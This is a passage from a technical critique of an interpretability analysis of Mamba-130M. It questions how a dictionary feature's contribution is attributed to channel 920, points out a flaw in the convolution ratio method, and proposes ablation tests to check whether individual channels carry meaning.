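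if one ignores the normalisation between layers. Read from right to left, this is the token's value in the channel, the share that reaches token t, the gate, and the weight that the feature gives to that channel. The formula in the post leaves out $W_o$ and the input matrix $W_a$, and so treats inner channels as if they were residual coordinates. The largest contribution to feature 3498 came from channel 920 in layer 0, which carried the word "eat" to the end of the prompt.

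This result is appealing because it connects one dictionary feature, one channel and one word, but the causal tests all concern the feature. The post reports no experiment that silences channel 920, so the only evidence for the channel's role comes from the attribution formula. The post also gives no figures for how accurately the MambaCoders reproduce their layers, and it examines only this one circuit.

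The post's treatment of the convolution is also weak. It divides each channel's value after the convolution by its value before, and uses the ratio as a scaling factor at that token. Suppose a channel is 0 at the current token and 1 at the previous one, and the convolution passes on the earlier value. The ratio is then 1 divided by 0. If the current value were small instead of 0, the ratio would be finite but very large, and the calculation would attribute information from the previous token to the current one. Layer 17 of Mamba-130M has a delayed write of this kind, so the method could easily misrepresent the induction circuit.

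### What happens to a feature inside the layer?

The convolution can also change a feature's direction. For example, a feature might raise two inner channels by 1 each at a single token. If the first channel's filter passes on only the current value and the second's only the previous one, the convolution outputs (1, 0) at that token and (0, 1) at the next. A dictionary trained on this output would probably give the feature two entries, one for each of these perpendicular directions.

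SiLU then makes each feature's effect depend on the other features present, for the same reason that a channel's output cannot be divided exactly between tokens. After the recurrence, the gate multiplies each channel by a different factor, which changes the direction again. Knowing that a feature is present before the layer is therefore not enough to predict what the layer stores or when.

WriteSAE starts from the finished state and skips these steps, so its entries do not explain how the layer produced a write. The same limitation applies to Gated DeltaNet. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) describes how the model applies a short convolution and SiLU to the queries, keys and values before they reach the memory.

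Researchers could learn one dictionary before these steps and another after them, then record which features in the second tend to follow which features in the first. The record would hold on average, for texts like those used to build it. The filters, decay rates and gates give the exact rule in terms of channels. A full account of a layer will likely need dictionary features to describe what the layer receives and stores, and channels to explain how it turns one into the other.

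The calculation can depend on channels without any single channel being meaningful. To test whether channel 920 is meaningful, researchers could ablate it on the toast prompt and check whether "hungry" is still the top prediction, then do the same with channels of similar size that contribute little to feature 3498. If only ablating channel 920 changed the prediction, and the channel also carried "eat" in other sentences but not unrelated words, it would have a meaning of its own. If "hungry" stayed the top prediction until dozens of channels were ablated, the direction across them would be the better unit to interpret.
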